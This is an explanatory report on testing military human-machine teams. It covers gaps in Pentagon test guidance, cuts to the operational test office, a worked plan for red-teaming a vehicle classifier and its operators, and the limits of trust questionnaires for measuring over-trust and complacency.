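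That is good advice for measuring a machine, but someone studying the team needs both known failures and easy successes. A known failure lets testers see whether the operator notices it. Experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that a long run of easy successes leads operators to stop checking. A trial of only borderline cases would keep operators alert and probably make them look more careful than they are in service. Testers could avoid this problem by keeping the discarded cases in a separate file for use with operators.

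### The gap between adversarial testing and teaming

The guidebook covers adversaries and it covers human-machine teams, but it does little to connect them. The gap is visible in its lists of which methods suit which challenges:

| Part of the guidebook | What it lists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges of human-autonomy teaming | 17 of the 29 methods | Adversarial testing, failure path testing and post-acceptance testing |
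| Adversarial testing | Five challenges, including exploitable vulnerabilities | Teaming |
| Post-acceptance testing, which includes red-teaming | Nine challenges, including personnel | Teaming as a challenge of its own, though the entry on personnel mentions it |

The guidebook describes adversarial testing as using simulated enemy forces and hostile AI to find weaknesses in a system. Testers probe the system repeatedly with different kinds of attack, build realistic enemy scenarios and check that its layers of defence hold. The section on adversarial testing doesn't discuss the operator, and its only suggested reading is a technical paper on generating adversarial tests for autonomous vehicles in simulation.

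A hypothetical case shows what both kinds of test could miss. One operator supervises ten uncrewed supply vehicles. When smoke blinds a vehicle's sensors, it stops and signals the operator to drive it out, which takes 40 seconds. A stationary vehicle is reasonably safe for two minutes, after which enemy artillery can probably hit it. In an adversarial test, the testers blind one vehicle with smoke, and it passes because it stops safely and signals for help. In a teaming test, one vehicle runs into fog, and the team passes because the operator gets it out in 40 seconds. But if an enemy sets off smoke around all ten vehicles at once, the operator has time to rescue only three before artillery can probably hit the other seven.

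Both tests were adequately designed for their purposes. The failure appears only when an adversary chooses when to act and targets the limits of the operator's attention. The decoys and jamming described earlier work in a similar way.

The guidebook does not prevent such a test. It encourages testers to combine methods, and a few of those it recommends for teaming could easily include an adversary. In live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real equipment with simulators and computer-generated forces, testers expose a real vehicle to simulated threats. The guidebook describes this as a realistic setting for both the operators' decisions and the machine. It also recommends connecting the autonomy software to operator simulators to examine, among other things, how well the operators' confidence matches the system's performance. An experienced team could add smoke or a false message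 to either kind of trial.

The omission is more likely to matter to a planner who uses the matrix as a checklist. Someone who looks up "teaming" will find 17 methods, none of which is adversarial testing, and may reasonably think the list is complete. The manual, which is binding, has a similar gap in its list of places to attack, so a planner who consults it would not find the link between teaming and adversarial testing there either.

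The guidebook explicitly calls for red-teaming as part of post-acceptance testing, which continues after a force has accepted a system for use. Dedicated red teams are to try to exploit vulnerabilities or induce failures in the fielded system. The guidebook explains that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. The same section mentions assessing operators' interactions with the system, their workload and the effectiveness of the human-machine team, and using the results in training and doctrine. It does not tell the red team to target the operator as well as the system.

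Late red-teaming can detect complacency and skill fade, which take time to develop. But by then the force has usually settled the interface, the number of operators and the division of work, and the Patriot cases show that these can matter more than anything the operator does on the day. Training is the easiest thing left to change, so a late red team will be under pressure to recommend changes to training, whatever it finds. The drawbacks that the guidebook lists, including disruption to normal operations, also give commanders a reason to postpone the exercise.

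Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming the whole system throughout its development, rather than leaving it until the end, and red-teaming the model separately, with teams that combine several kinds of expertise. Their framework is for AI in general, and they don't test it on a military system. Applied to a military human-machine team, it would mean trying to defeat the operator and machine together in a simulator during development, and again with an experienced unit after fielding.

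### Who is left to check the work

The armed services' own test agencies plan and run operational tests. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote Manual 5000.101, oversees their work. For programmes on its oversight list, the office reviews test strategies and decides whether to allow exceptions to the manual. It would therefore be the natural body to object to a teaming evaluation that consists only of a questionnaire.

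In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited it to 30 civilian posts. According to the order, an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office would also keep 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and that it had employed 94 people before the order.

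Some of the posts have since come back. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
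| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources differ on how many civilian posts the office had before the cuts. A letter to Hegseth from members of the Senate and House armed services committees, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), also cites GAO but gives 126 authorised posts. On either count, the office had no more than about half its former civilian posts in January 2026. GAO's breakdown shows no part of the office devoted to AI or human factors, although specialists in those subjects may work in the warfare teams.

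The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. There were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and just under four with the posts restored by January 2026. A programme that has left the list must still follow the manual, but the office no longer routinely reviews its test strategy.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which partly supports Hegseth's argument. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Both problems are serious for human-machine teaming because the manual's wording is so open. An officer who knows radar but not human factors can confirm that a test strategy contains a section on teaming, but will find it much harder to judge whether the planned test would reveal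 complacency. An officer with too many programmes also has little time to look into it.

The order also ended the office's contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that this terminated all of the Institute for Defense Analyses' tasks for the office. The institute had managed the Pentagon's raw test data as well as publishing its teaming metrics. Senator Warren's office quoted GAO findings that test officers lost access to the central collection of test data for about two months while taking over programmes from colleagues who had left.

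The letter also raises a problem with programmes that use the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding. GAO reported concerns that the services might be using it to avoid operational and live fire tests. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the oversight list. Software that suppliers update every few weeks seems well suited to this route, so some human-machine teams may reach units before anyone outside the service has examined how operators use them.

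Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether any programme has evaluated its human-machine team as the manual requires, because by 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Those reports set out what testers had found in major weapon programmes and would have been an obvious place to look.

Congress has tried to reverse part of the decline. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its statutory work, and to provide resources for contracts with federally funded research centres. The letter, which opposes the cuts and calls on Hegseth to undo them, argues that GAO's audit shows the Pentagon isn't meeting this obligation. GAO asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes. The office is analysing its own workforce and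 workload, and the letter asks how the office will measure its performance if automation and AI take over some staff duties, a change that would put the officers who oversee tests of human-machine teams in such a team themselves.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to issue test rules. In March 2026 it released a manual on cyber testing during development that applies to all its systems (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). The cyber section of the operational test office has also come closest to its old size, with 9 of its 10 posts restored by January 2026, compared with 5 of 19 in land and expeditionary warfare.

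## How is a red-team exercise planned and run?

The Defence Science and Technology Group says that the planners of a red-team exercise must be clear about what they are testing, set suitable objectives, choose a method that will give meaningful results, and work within their resources.

In an illustrative exercise with invented numbers, a unit has 60 operators who check the classifier from the truck example. Each operator sees an image of a labelled vehicle and approves or rejects the label. Vehicles approved as launchers go on the target list. The classifier mislabels 5% of vehicles in open desert and 30% in woodland. The unit's commander wants to know whether the operators would catch these mistakes, and can spare 20 operators for three days. The operator and the classifier could fail together in far more ways than 20 people can test in that time, so the red team first lists the possible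 failures and chooses which to test.

### Analysing who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards before they cause harm. It treats safety as a matter of control, because accidents can happen when a person or a computer acts wrongly on a mistaken belief, as well as when a part breaks. It therefore suits cases like the truck, where nothing broke. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

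Analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders can't accept. For the classifier, one loss (L-1) is the death or injury of people who are not legitimate targets. Another (L-2) is an attack by an enemy launcher that the unit could have found. Leveson and Thomas advise against including causes such as "human error" in this list.

The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. Here, the hazards are that the target list contains a civilian vehicle (H-1) or lacks a launcher that the drone filmed (H-2). A civilian truck on the list is a hazard even though a planner may notice the mistake or the truck may drive away, because the unit can't count on either. "The operator is distracted" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it doesn't belong at this stage.

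The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back to them:

| Controller | Actions | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Unit commander | Sets shifts and the number of images per hour | Number of labels cleared per hour |
| Operator | Approves, rejects or corrects labels | Video, label and the classifier's confidence score |
| Strike planner | Orders or cancels strikes | Target list, and sometimes footage of the strike |

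Even this small diagram shows two gaps. Nobody tells the operators whether the labels they approved were right, so they can't correct their mental model of the classifier. The commander's figures measure speed but not mistakes.

In the third step, analysts take each action and consider four ways in which it could cause a hazard. For approving a label, they might write:

| How the action goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
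|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The operator doesn't approve a correct "launcher" label | H-2 |
| Taken when it does harm | The operator approves a "launcher" label on a truck | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator approves a label before the video has loaded | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Doesn't apply, because an approval is a single click | None |

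The last row would matter for an action that takes time. For example, an operator might stop following a vehicle with the camera just before the vehicle leaves the trees. Leveson and Thomas insist that every entry include its context. Approving a label, for example, is the operator's job, and it is dangerous only when the label is wrong or the operator has no way of knowing whether it is right.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why someone would take the dangerous action. An operator who has seen only correct labels for hours may believe that checking wastes time. The video may freeze while labels keep arriving, so the operator checks new labels against an old picture. The commander may see that operators are clearing labels quickly and raise the hourly rate until nobody can check properly.

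Leveson and Thomas also include scenarios in which someone takes the right action but it has no effect. For example, an operator might correctly reject the label on the truck after the planners' software has already copied it to the target list, and testers who watched only the operator would wrongly record a success.

Beginners often get stuck at this last step. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal structure for writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can see which ones are missing.

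The best-documented use of STPA on a military AI system was on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an analysis done before neural networks flew the aircraft in a July 2023 test. During a flight, control passed between a person, a conventional autopilot and the AI, according to MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. The Department of Defense reports that the analysts started after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews and still found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some procedures for handing control between the person and the AI were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to return the aircraft safely to human control might not have been safe.

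This is good evidence that STPA can uncover problems that standard reviews overlook, but it is a single case, and one of its two authors also co-wrote the handbook. The Department of Defense doesn't compare STPA with another method given the same time and experts, and it warns that the quality of the results depends heavily on who does the analysis. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. Analysts can say that an operator might stop checking after a long run of correct labels, but they need an exercise to find out how often operators do.

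The aircraft was also very different from a decision aid. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie, 2025) applies the method to AI that processes language and images, which is more like the classifier.

### Pairing the operator's loop with the machine's

A control diagram is less useful for analysing the few seconds in which the classifier shows a label and the operator reacts to it. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) offer a method for studying such exchanges, which gives the person and the machine an OODA loop each and examines the points where the loops meet. *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, an earlier NATO paper, proposed joining the loops as a way to reason about people and machines together, and LaMonica and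 colleagues published the paired diagrams in 2022. Larwood and colleagues add a procedure for finding failures.

Analysts first draw a diagram of the activity with a separate lane for each party. They mark every arrow that crosses lanes, where one party does something that the other observes. They apply a general list of failures to each of these exchanges, then rewrite the failures to fit the system. Finally, they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

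Larwood and colleagues suggest two sets of questions. One concerns the person's intent: do they mean to use the output as the designer expected? The answers fall under Parasuraman and Riley's headings of use, misuse, disuse and abuse. The other set concerns the machine's behaviour. Applied to the moment when the classifier shows a label, it might produce these answers:

| Question about the machine | Possible failure |
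|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable? | Labels are usually right in the desert but often wrong in woodland |
| Bias: do the errors follow a pattern? | The classifier repeatedly mistakes long trucks for launchers |
| Variability: does the same input always give the same output? | Probably none, because this classifier gives identical pictures identical labels |
| Stability: can a small change in the input change the output a lot? | The label flickers between "truck" and "launcher" as branches move |
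| Uncertainty: how does the machine handle and report confidence? | The score is 90% in both places, though labels are less reliable in woodland |
| Robustness: does performance decline gradually outside normal conditions? | Accuracy collapses in the first snow, without warning |

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on a fictional tool that advises air traffic controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. They took the idea from an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. One failure in their analysis is a recommendation that the controller can't understand. After several such recommendations, the controller may ignore the tool even when its advice is good (disuse), or may start accepting advice without understanding it (misuse). They trace this failure back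 to two possible causes, unusual data and small changes in the input that keep reshuffling the queue.

For the classifier, the most useful result comes from the loops running at different speeds. The classifier may update its label several times a second, but a proper check takes the operator 30 seconds. Suppose the operator sees the label "truck", checks the video, agrees, and clicks "approve" just as the label changes to "launcher". The log will show that the operator approved a launcher. The question about stability leads directly to this problem, whereas an STPA analyst could find it under "too late" only by thinking to ask how the label behaves during the check.

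Analysts who look only at exchanges between the operator and the classifier will miss other problems, such as a commander who keeps raising the hourly rate or a target list that retains rejected labels. Larwood and colleagues present their method as an addition to human-factors and safety engineering. They demonstrate it only on the invented example, so nobody yet knows how many real failures it would find.

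Neither STPA nor the paired loops can prove that the team is safe. According to CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, assessing the safety of autonomous systems is an open research problem, and current assurance methods fall short for human-machine teams. A red team can still use both analyses to decide what to test.

### From findings to hypotheses

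To turn a finding into a test, the red team has to state what the operators will do and what result would show the prediction to be wrong. Two findings from the analysis are suitable:

| Finding | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| STPA: operators get no word of their mistakes, so a run of correct labels makes checking seem pointless | Operators will catch a smaller share of wrong labels after a long run of correct ones than before it |
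| Paired loops: the label can change while the operator is checking it | Operators will approve more wrong labels when the label changes during the check than when it stays the same |

The red team also decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, which in this exercise is ten percentage points. Otherwise, a disappointed supplier could dismiss a large fall as trivial, or a zealous red team could exaggerate a small one.

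The team can establish some findings without operators. For example, an engineer can reject a test label and check whether it stays on the target list.

### Who takes part

The exercise has four groups, and what each of them knows is as important as what it does:

| Group | Task | Knows which labels are wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | Chooses the failures to test and designs the injects | Yes |
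| Operators | Do their normal job | No |
| Exercise control | Runs the schedule, introduces the injects and can stop the exercise | Yes |
| Observers | Record what the operators do and say | No |

The observers are not given the answers, to avoid what the Defence Science and Technology Group lists as the "curse of knowledge", the inability to see a problem as someone without the answer would. An observer who knows that image 47 shows a truck will find the truck obvious and judge the operator harshly. The same list includes congruence bias, testing only the explanation one would like to accept. A red team that expects complacency should therefore ask an outsider to look for other reasons why operators might miss errors, such as tiredness or a dim screen.

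In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) at Sandia National Laboratories describe a method for testing the machine-learning component of a system. They recommend that the assessment team be independent of both the developers and the people who run the mission, because otherwise its members may fear for their careers or working relationships. This advice is at least as relevant to a red team whose report may embarrass a commander. Smith and colleagues also recommend that the team agree on the scope and rules of engagement at the start and receive all available information about the system.

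The operators should be typical of the unit. A commander or supplier who wants a good result may offer a "golden crew", a hand-picked group of the most experienced people, some of whom may have helped to develop the tool. Such a crew can show that a design is hopeless, because few others will catch errors that the experts miss, but its success is weak evidence of how the rest of the unit would perform. In the example, the red team draws 20 names at random from the roster of 60, including recent arrivals and people who have just finished a week of nights. They get only the unit's normal training. The red team records each person's experience so that it can tell later whether the misses came mainly from novices.

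### The measured sessions

The operators work on recorded images, so that exercise control can show them all the same problems and mistakes don't affect real targets. Before the exercise, two image analysts identify each vehicle without seeing the label and without a time limit. The red team drops any image on which the analysts disagree, because it would be unfair to expect an operator to identify the vehicle in 30 seconds. For the seeded errors, the red team uses mistakes that the classifier made in earlier tests, because invented ones might be too easy to spot or unlike anything the classifier would produce.

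Each operator completes four sessions over two days:

| Session | Images | Labels | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | None, so operators identify the vehicles themselves | 1 hour |
| Early block | 100 | 90 right, 10 wrong | 1 hour |
| Clean run | 200 | All right | 2 hours |
| Late block | 100 | 90 right, 10 wrong | 1 hour |

The clean run and the late block take place on the second day with no pause between them, so the operators can't tell where one ends and the other begins.

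The operator receives an image every 36 seconds. A proper check takes 30 seconds, which leaves six for a second task, keeping a radio log. The exercise includes this task because complacency appears mainly when people have other work to do. The operator still has time to check every image, so a lack of time can't explain a missed error.

Half the images in each block show desert and half show woodland. Two of the ten wrong labels are on desert images and eight are on woodland images, where the real classifier also makes most of its mistakes. Ten of the 90 correct labels in each block are on vehicles that look doubtful, such as a real launcher half covered by a net. These ten labels let the red team see whether operators who catch many errors do so by rejecting whatever looks odd.

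The baseline shows how well the operators perform without the classifier. If they can't recognise a partly hidden truck in an unlabelled image, they may accept a wrong label on a similar truck more because of poor recognition than because of misplaced trust. The red team prepares three sets of images of similar difficulty and rotates them among the baseline, the early block and the late block. Otherwise, the effect of a harder set could be mistaken for a change in the operators.

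The late block comes after two hours of work, so tiredness could also explain a fall in the number of errors caught. To check this, ten of the operators do the baseline at the start of the first day, and the other ten do it straight after the late block. If the tired group identifies unlabelled vehicles about as well as the fresh group, tiredness becomes a weaker explanation. With only ten people in each group, the comparison would reveal only a large difference.

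Practice should raise scores in the late block, because by then the operators have had more time with the task and have already met some wrong labels. A fall in the late block would therefore be fairly convincing evidence that the clean run had an effect, but a level score could mean either that it had none or that practice hid it.

### Other injects

The third day starts with a short test of the changing labels. Each operator sees ten wrong labels mixed in with correct ones, and five of the wrong labels change during the check. Some correct labels also change, so that operators don't learn to treat a change as a sign of a mistake.

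The operators then work in pairs on a simulated mission, in which exercise control introduces several other problems:

| Inject | What exercise control does | What observers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing label | Leaves a launcher unlabelled | Whether anyone searches outside the boxes |
| Conditions outside the machine's competence | Switches to snow, or shows a type of vehicle that the classifier never learned | Whether operators notice and start checking more |
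| Degraded link | Freezes the video while labels keep arriving | How long operators go on approving |
| Workload spike | Doubles the flow of images for ten minutes | Which checks operators drop, and whether they ask for help |
| Enemy deception | Shows a series of decoys, followed by a real launcher | Whether the false alarms lead operators to reject the real one |

During the workload spike an image arrives every 18 seconds, so even a perfect operator can't check them all. Counting misses in those ten minutes would make little sense. A good crew might check the woodland labels first, or tell the commander that it can't keep up.

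At first, exercise control introduces these problems one at a time, with a quiet spell between them, so that observers can see how a pair works before, during and after each one. If the video froze during a workload spike, nobody could tell which had caused a mistake. Towards the end of the day, exercise control combines the decoys with the spike, as a real opponent might.

For the deception inject, the staff need only reproduce the effect of a trick on the operator's screen, without working out how to fool the real classifier. This saves time and keeps the exercise papers free of instructions that an opponent could use if they leaked.

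### Following a failure path

A failure path is a sequence of events that could end in an error or another unwanted outcome. The Department of Defense recommends testing these paths by giving a system invalid or unexpected inputs, cutting its network connection, or limiting its memory. Testers then check whether the software gives a useful error message, records the fault, and recovers or reduces its functions in an orderly way. This is mainly a method for testing software, but a red team can also trace how a failure affects the operator and then the target list.

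For the frozen video, the path has five points at which someone or something could prevent harm:

| Point on the path | What should happen | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The video link fails | A backup link takes over | Software test |
| Frames stop arriving | The software detects it | Software test |
| The last frame stays on the screen | A clear warning appears | Software test |
| Labels keep arriving | The operator notices and stops approving | Exercise with operators |
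| Some labels have already gone through | The planners learn which ones to distrust | Exercise with operators and planners |

One engineer can test the first three points without any operators. If the screen shows no warning, the unit can fix that before taking up 20 people's time. The last point is easy to forget. An operator who notices the frozen picture after four minutes will already have dealt with six or seven labels, and stopping won't remove the ones already on the target list.

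The Department of Defense also wants testers to record what caused each failure and how to reproduce it, to look for patterns across failures, and to repeat the tests whenever the code changes. An automated software test takes almost no effort to repeat. Repeating a test with people is harder, because someone who has been fooled by a frozen picture will look for it next time. A retest needs new images and, if possible, new operators. With 60 operators, the unit could run three rounds of 20 before it had to use anyone twice.

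The Department of Defense concedes that a complex system has too many failure paths to test them all. The red team can use the list of losses from the STPA to choose which paths to test, since one that ends with a civilian truck on the target list deserves more attention than one that ends with a formatting error in a log.

### Whether seeded errors distort the result

In this example, each operator sees 400 labels over the early block, the clean run and the late block, and 20 of them are wrong. That 5% error rate is the same as the classifier's in the desert and well below its rate in woodland. A sceptical commander might still object that no operator meets ten wrong labels in an hour of real work, but these rates make the objection fairly weak.

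The objection is much stronger for a more accurate machine. If a classifier made one mistake in 1,000 labels, an operator would have to check about 10,000 images to see ten mistakes, which would take 100 hours at the pace of this exercise. Testers of a very reliable machine have to plant errors at a higher rate than would occur naturally, or they will learn almost nothing about how operators handle errors.

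Frequent errors tend to keep operators alert, so a bad score in an exercise is more informative than a good one. Operators who miss half the wrong labels would probably miss at least half on an ordinary day, while operators who catch nearly all of them have shown only that they can do so when errors are common. The first wrong label in the late block comes closest to real conditions because it follows 200 correct labels. The red team should report results for it separately, even though 20 operators provide only 20 such observations. Exercise control varies the label's position between operators so that they can't warn each other when to expect it.

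Planted errors could teach operators to distrust a useful classifier, which might also worry the commander. The clean run could have the opposite effect and leave operators believing that the classifier hardly ever makes mistakes. Drawing the errors from the classifier's own record helps prevent undue distrust, and a proper debriefing should help with both problems. The red team can check for lasting damage by giving the operators another short set of labels a month later. The exercise has done some harm if they reject more correct labels than before, but it has probably improved their judgement if they only spend longer on woodland images.

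### Stop rules and consent

Exercise control writes its stop rules before the first session. In this exercise, it stops everything if a practice label reaches a real target list or if the unit has a real emergency. It stops an operator's session if the operator asks or shows signs of distress. If a technical fault changes an inject, it ends that part and discards the data. Exercise control doesn't stop for poor performance, though a commander who is watching may want it to.

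Exercises with real vehicles need more protection. The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance, in which separate software monitors the autonomous system and can take over and bring it to a safe state. The takeover also needs testing, as the XQ-58A analysis showed.

The exercise also deceives its participants, who believe the labels are the classifier's normal output. Asking them to agree to each planted error would defeat the purpose. The red team can still tell them beforehand that it is studying how people and the classifier work together, that some information on the screen may be wrong, and that it will explain everything at the end. This warning may make them slightly more careful than usual, but it is worth giving so that their consent is honest.

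Soldiers may find it hard to refuse a superior's request, so someone outside their chain of command should ask for their consent. Anyone should be able to decline or withdraw without the commander learning why. The red team stores results under code numbers and gives the commander only group figures. It sets these rules before the exercise, because a commander who sees that one operator missed 15 of the 20 errors will be tempted to act on it. If the exercise counts as research on human participants, an ethics committee must normally approve the plan.

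A unit may make a red-team exercise part of compulsory training. Operators then can't refuse to take part, which makes protection from punishment and a full debriefing more important. Whether or not the training is compulsory, nobody should tell an operator, even for dramatic effect, that a mistake in the exercise has killed real people.

The debriefing takes place once all 20 operators have finished, so that early finishers don't reveal the plan to the others. Until then, no operator should use the classifier on real missions, because they have just seen 200 correct labels in a row and some will trust it far too much. In the debriefing, exercise control explains which labels it falsified and why, and gives the classifier's true error rates in desert and woodland. It also shows each operator, in private, a recording of the screen, in case they remember it differently. Operators can then ask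 the red team to delete their data.

### The after-action review

After the debriefing, the red team, the operators and the people responsible for the system meet to review what happened. Smith and colleagues recommend that assessors work out how each weakness affects the whole system's purpose, propose ways to reduce the weakness, and return to earlier steps if they find a gap. For the classifier, this means tracing each error as far as the target list, because twenty missed errors that a planner would have caught may matter less than two that nobody would have caught.

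Every finding needs an owner, a change and a retest. If the exercise confirmed the problems from the analysis, the review might produce this list:

| Finding | Owner | Change | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels keep arriving after the video freezes | Software manager | Hide the labels until the video returns | Cut the link again, first without operators |
| Operators approve labels that changed during the check | Interface designer | Hold the label still while an operator is checking it | New images and new operators |
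| Operators catch fewer errors after a clean run | Unit commander | Shorten the time each operator spends on the task | Repeat the early block, clean run and late block with 20 other operators |
| Rejected labels stay on the target list | Head of the targeting staff | Remove them automatically | Reject test labels and inspect the list |

The owner of each finding has to be someone with the power to make the change. If the review gave all four findings to the unit's training officer, that officer would tell the operators to be more vigilant, and the labels would keep changing while they checked. Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the decisions they accept, and a commander could own that measure. An operator who suddenly approves everything within three seconds may need a break.

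The review also sets the standard for each retest before anyone starts on the changes. A finding stays open until the retest meets that standard, or until a named commander accepts the remaining risk in writing.

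## How are over-trust and complacency measured?

No single instrument can measure over-trust, because it depends on both the machine's performance and the operator's behaviour. For the vehicle classifier, testers need to know how often operators accept its labels, how often the labels are right in the same conditions, and what operators believe about the classifier. To identify complacency, testers also need a record of how carefully operators checked the labels. Questionnaires are the cheapest way to collect evidence, but they show only what operators believe.

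### Trust questionnaires

The Institute for Defense Analyses developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a questionnaire in which respondents rate nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Four statements, such as "I understand the system's limitations", concern how well respondents understand the system, and five concern how well it performs. A high score could come from an excellent system or from an over-trusting operator. An operator can also be sure that they understand the system's limitations and be wrong.

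*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, an April 2022 presentation by Porter and Fealing, recommended TOAST for any person using any system, including for predicting misuse and disuse. Their July report with the same main title is less encouraging. They had 294 people, recruited online, sort pictures of live cartridges and empty casings with a program called Helper, which was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Participants first chose whether to use Helper for each picture, and later for four pictures at a time, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for mistakes.

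After the first phase, TOAST scores had fallen among people with the poor Helper and stayed level among people with the good one, so the scale responded to poor machine performance. But scores at the end of the experiment were almost uncorrelated with reliance (r = −0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one).

This experiment gives testers a reason not to assume that TOAST predicts reliance, but it doesn't show that the scale can't. Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how much more likely a person was to sort by hand as the penalty rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both score zero on this measure, although they relied on it to opposite degrees. The stakes were also low, with bonuses of at most a dollar.

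Other experiments have also found that trust and reliance do not always change together. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 people who judged whether images contained more blue or orange squares, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. When the aid disagreed with them, people in the first group tended to switch to its answer more often as the trials went on, and people in the second group less often. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant on its own.

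Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because they found AI socially easier to ask. A questionnaire would have missed this reliance.

By contrast, *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more were also more likely to follow its advice (r = 0.425). That correlation accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. However, the paper also reports negative correlations within each of the three groups, which received different kinds of explanation or none. The overall correlation may therefore reflect differences between the groups more than differences between people.

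A questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 is older and more widely used than TOAST. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the scale, criticises its development. The scale's developers tested single words but used full statements in the final version, without reporting how they got from the words to the statements, and reported no test of validity. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, note that testers routinely treat trust as a goal even though it may not perfectly predict reliance.

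*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the US Army's use of trust measures with crews who operated armed uncrewed vehicles in live-fire exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Live fire makes the risk more realistic than a one-dollar bonus does, but the crews' trust ratings still need to be compared with their behaviour.

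### Linking several measures to one outcome

The Pentagon's April 2024 test framework recommends linking behaviour, surveys and interviews to the same mission outcome. Researchers call this triangulation. In the classifier exercise, the outcome might be that a truck with a wrong "launcher" label reached the target list. For each such truck, the red team would compare the screen recording with the operator's survey answers and their explanation in an interview. The same mistake could have quite different causes:

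| Screen recording | Survey: expected accuracy in woodland | Interview | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in 3 seconds | 95% | "It doesn't get these wrong" | Over-trust |
| Approved in 3 seconds | 70% | "Four more were waiting" | Overload |
| Studied the video for 28 seconds | 70% | "I could see the launch tube" | Automation bias, or an image that is too hard |

The red team should question operators straight after each block and show them specific images in the interview, because answers to an end-of-day survey would be hard to connect with any particular truck.

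An operator who worries about their career may give cautious answers in both the survey and the interview, so the two are less independent than they seem. Agreement between either one and the screen recording is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between the survey and the interview.

The Institute for Defense Analyses offers a longer menu of measures. The framework by Wojton and colleagues divides them into capability (what the team brings to a test), interaction (how it works during the mission) and performance (what results). It applies these headings to the team, the human and the machine separately. A small selection looks like this:

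| | Team | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Clear roles, flow of information | Training, mental model | Sensors, knowledge of the mission |
| Interaction | Shared attention, transfer of workload | Trust, situation awareness, fatigue | Monitoring of threats, processing |
| Performance | Task success, time taken | Reliance, error rate | Error rate, time taken |

Trust and reliance are in different rows, which is a reason not to substitute one for the other in testing. Wojton and colleagues also argue that mission outcomes alone can't reveal a team's vulnerabilities, because a mission can succeed even when the person or the machine has done badly. If a strike planner happens to recognise the truck, the mission record will show a success but not the operator's mistake.

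The framework's team measures include intervention, which is how often teammates interrupt or change each other's actions. According to research that Wojton and colleagues cite, some intervention improves performance but too much harms it. A red team that praised operators simply for overriding the classifier more often could therefore harm the human-machine team's performance.

The framework defines dozens of measures, including physical fitness, but sets no pass marks and doesn't rank them, so a red team has to choose the few that fit its hypotheses. Many of its definitions come from work by Praveen Damacharla and others. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) found no agreed set of measures for comparing such teams.

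### Awareness, prediction and checking

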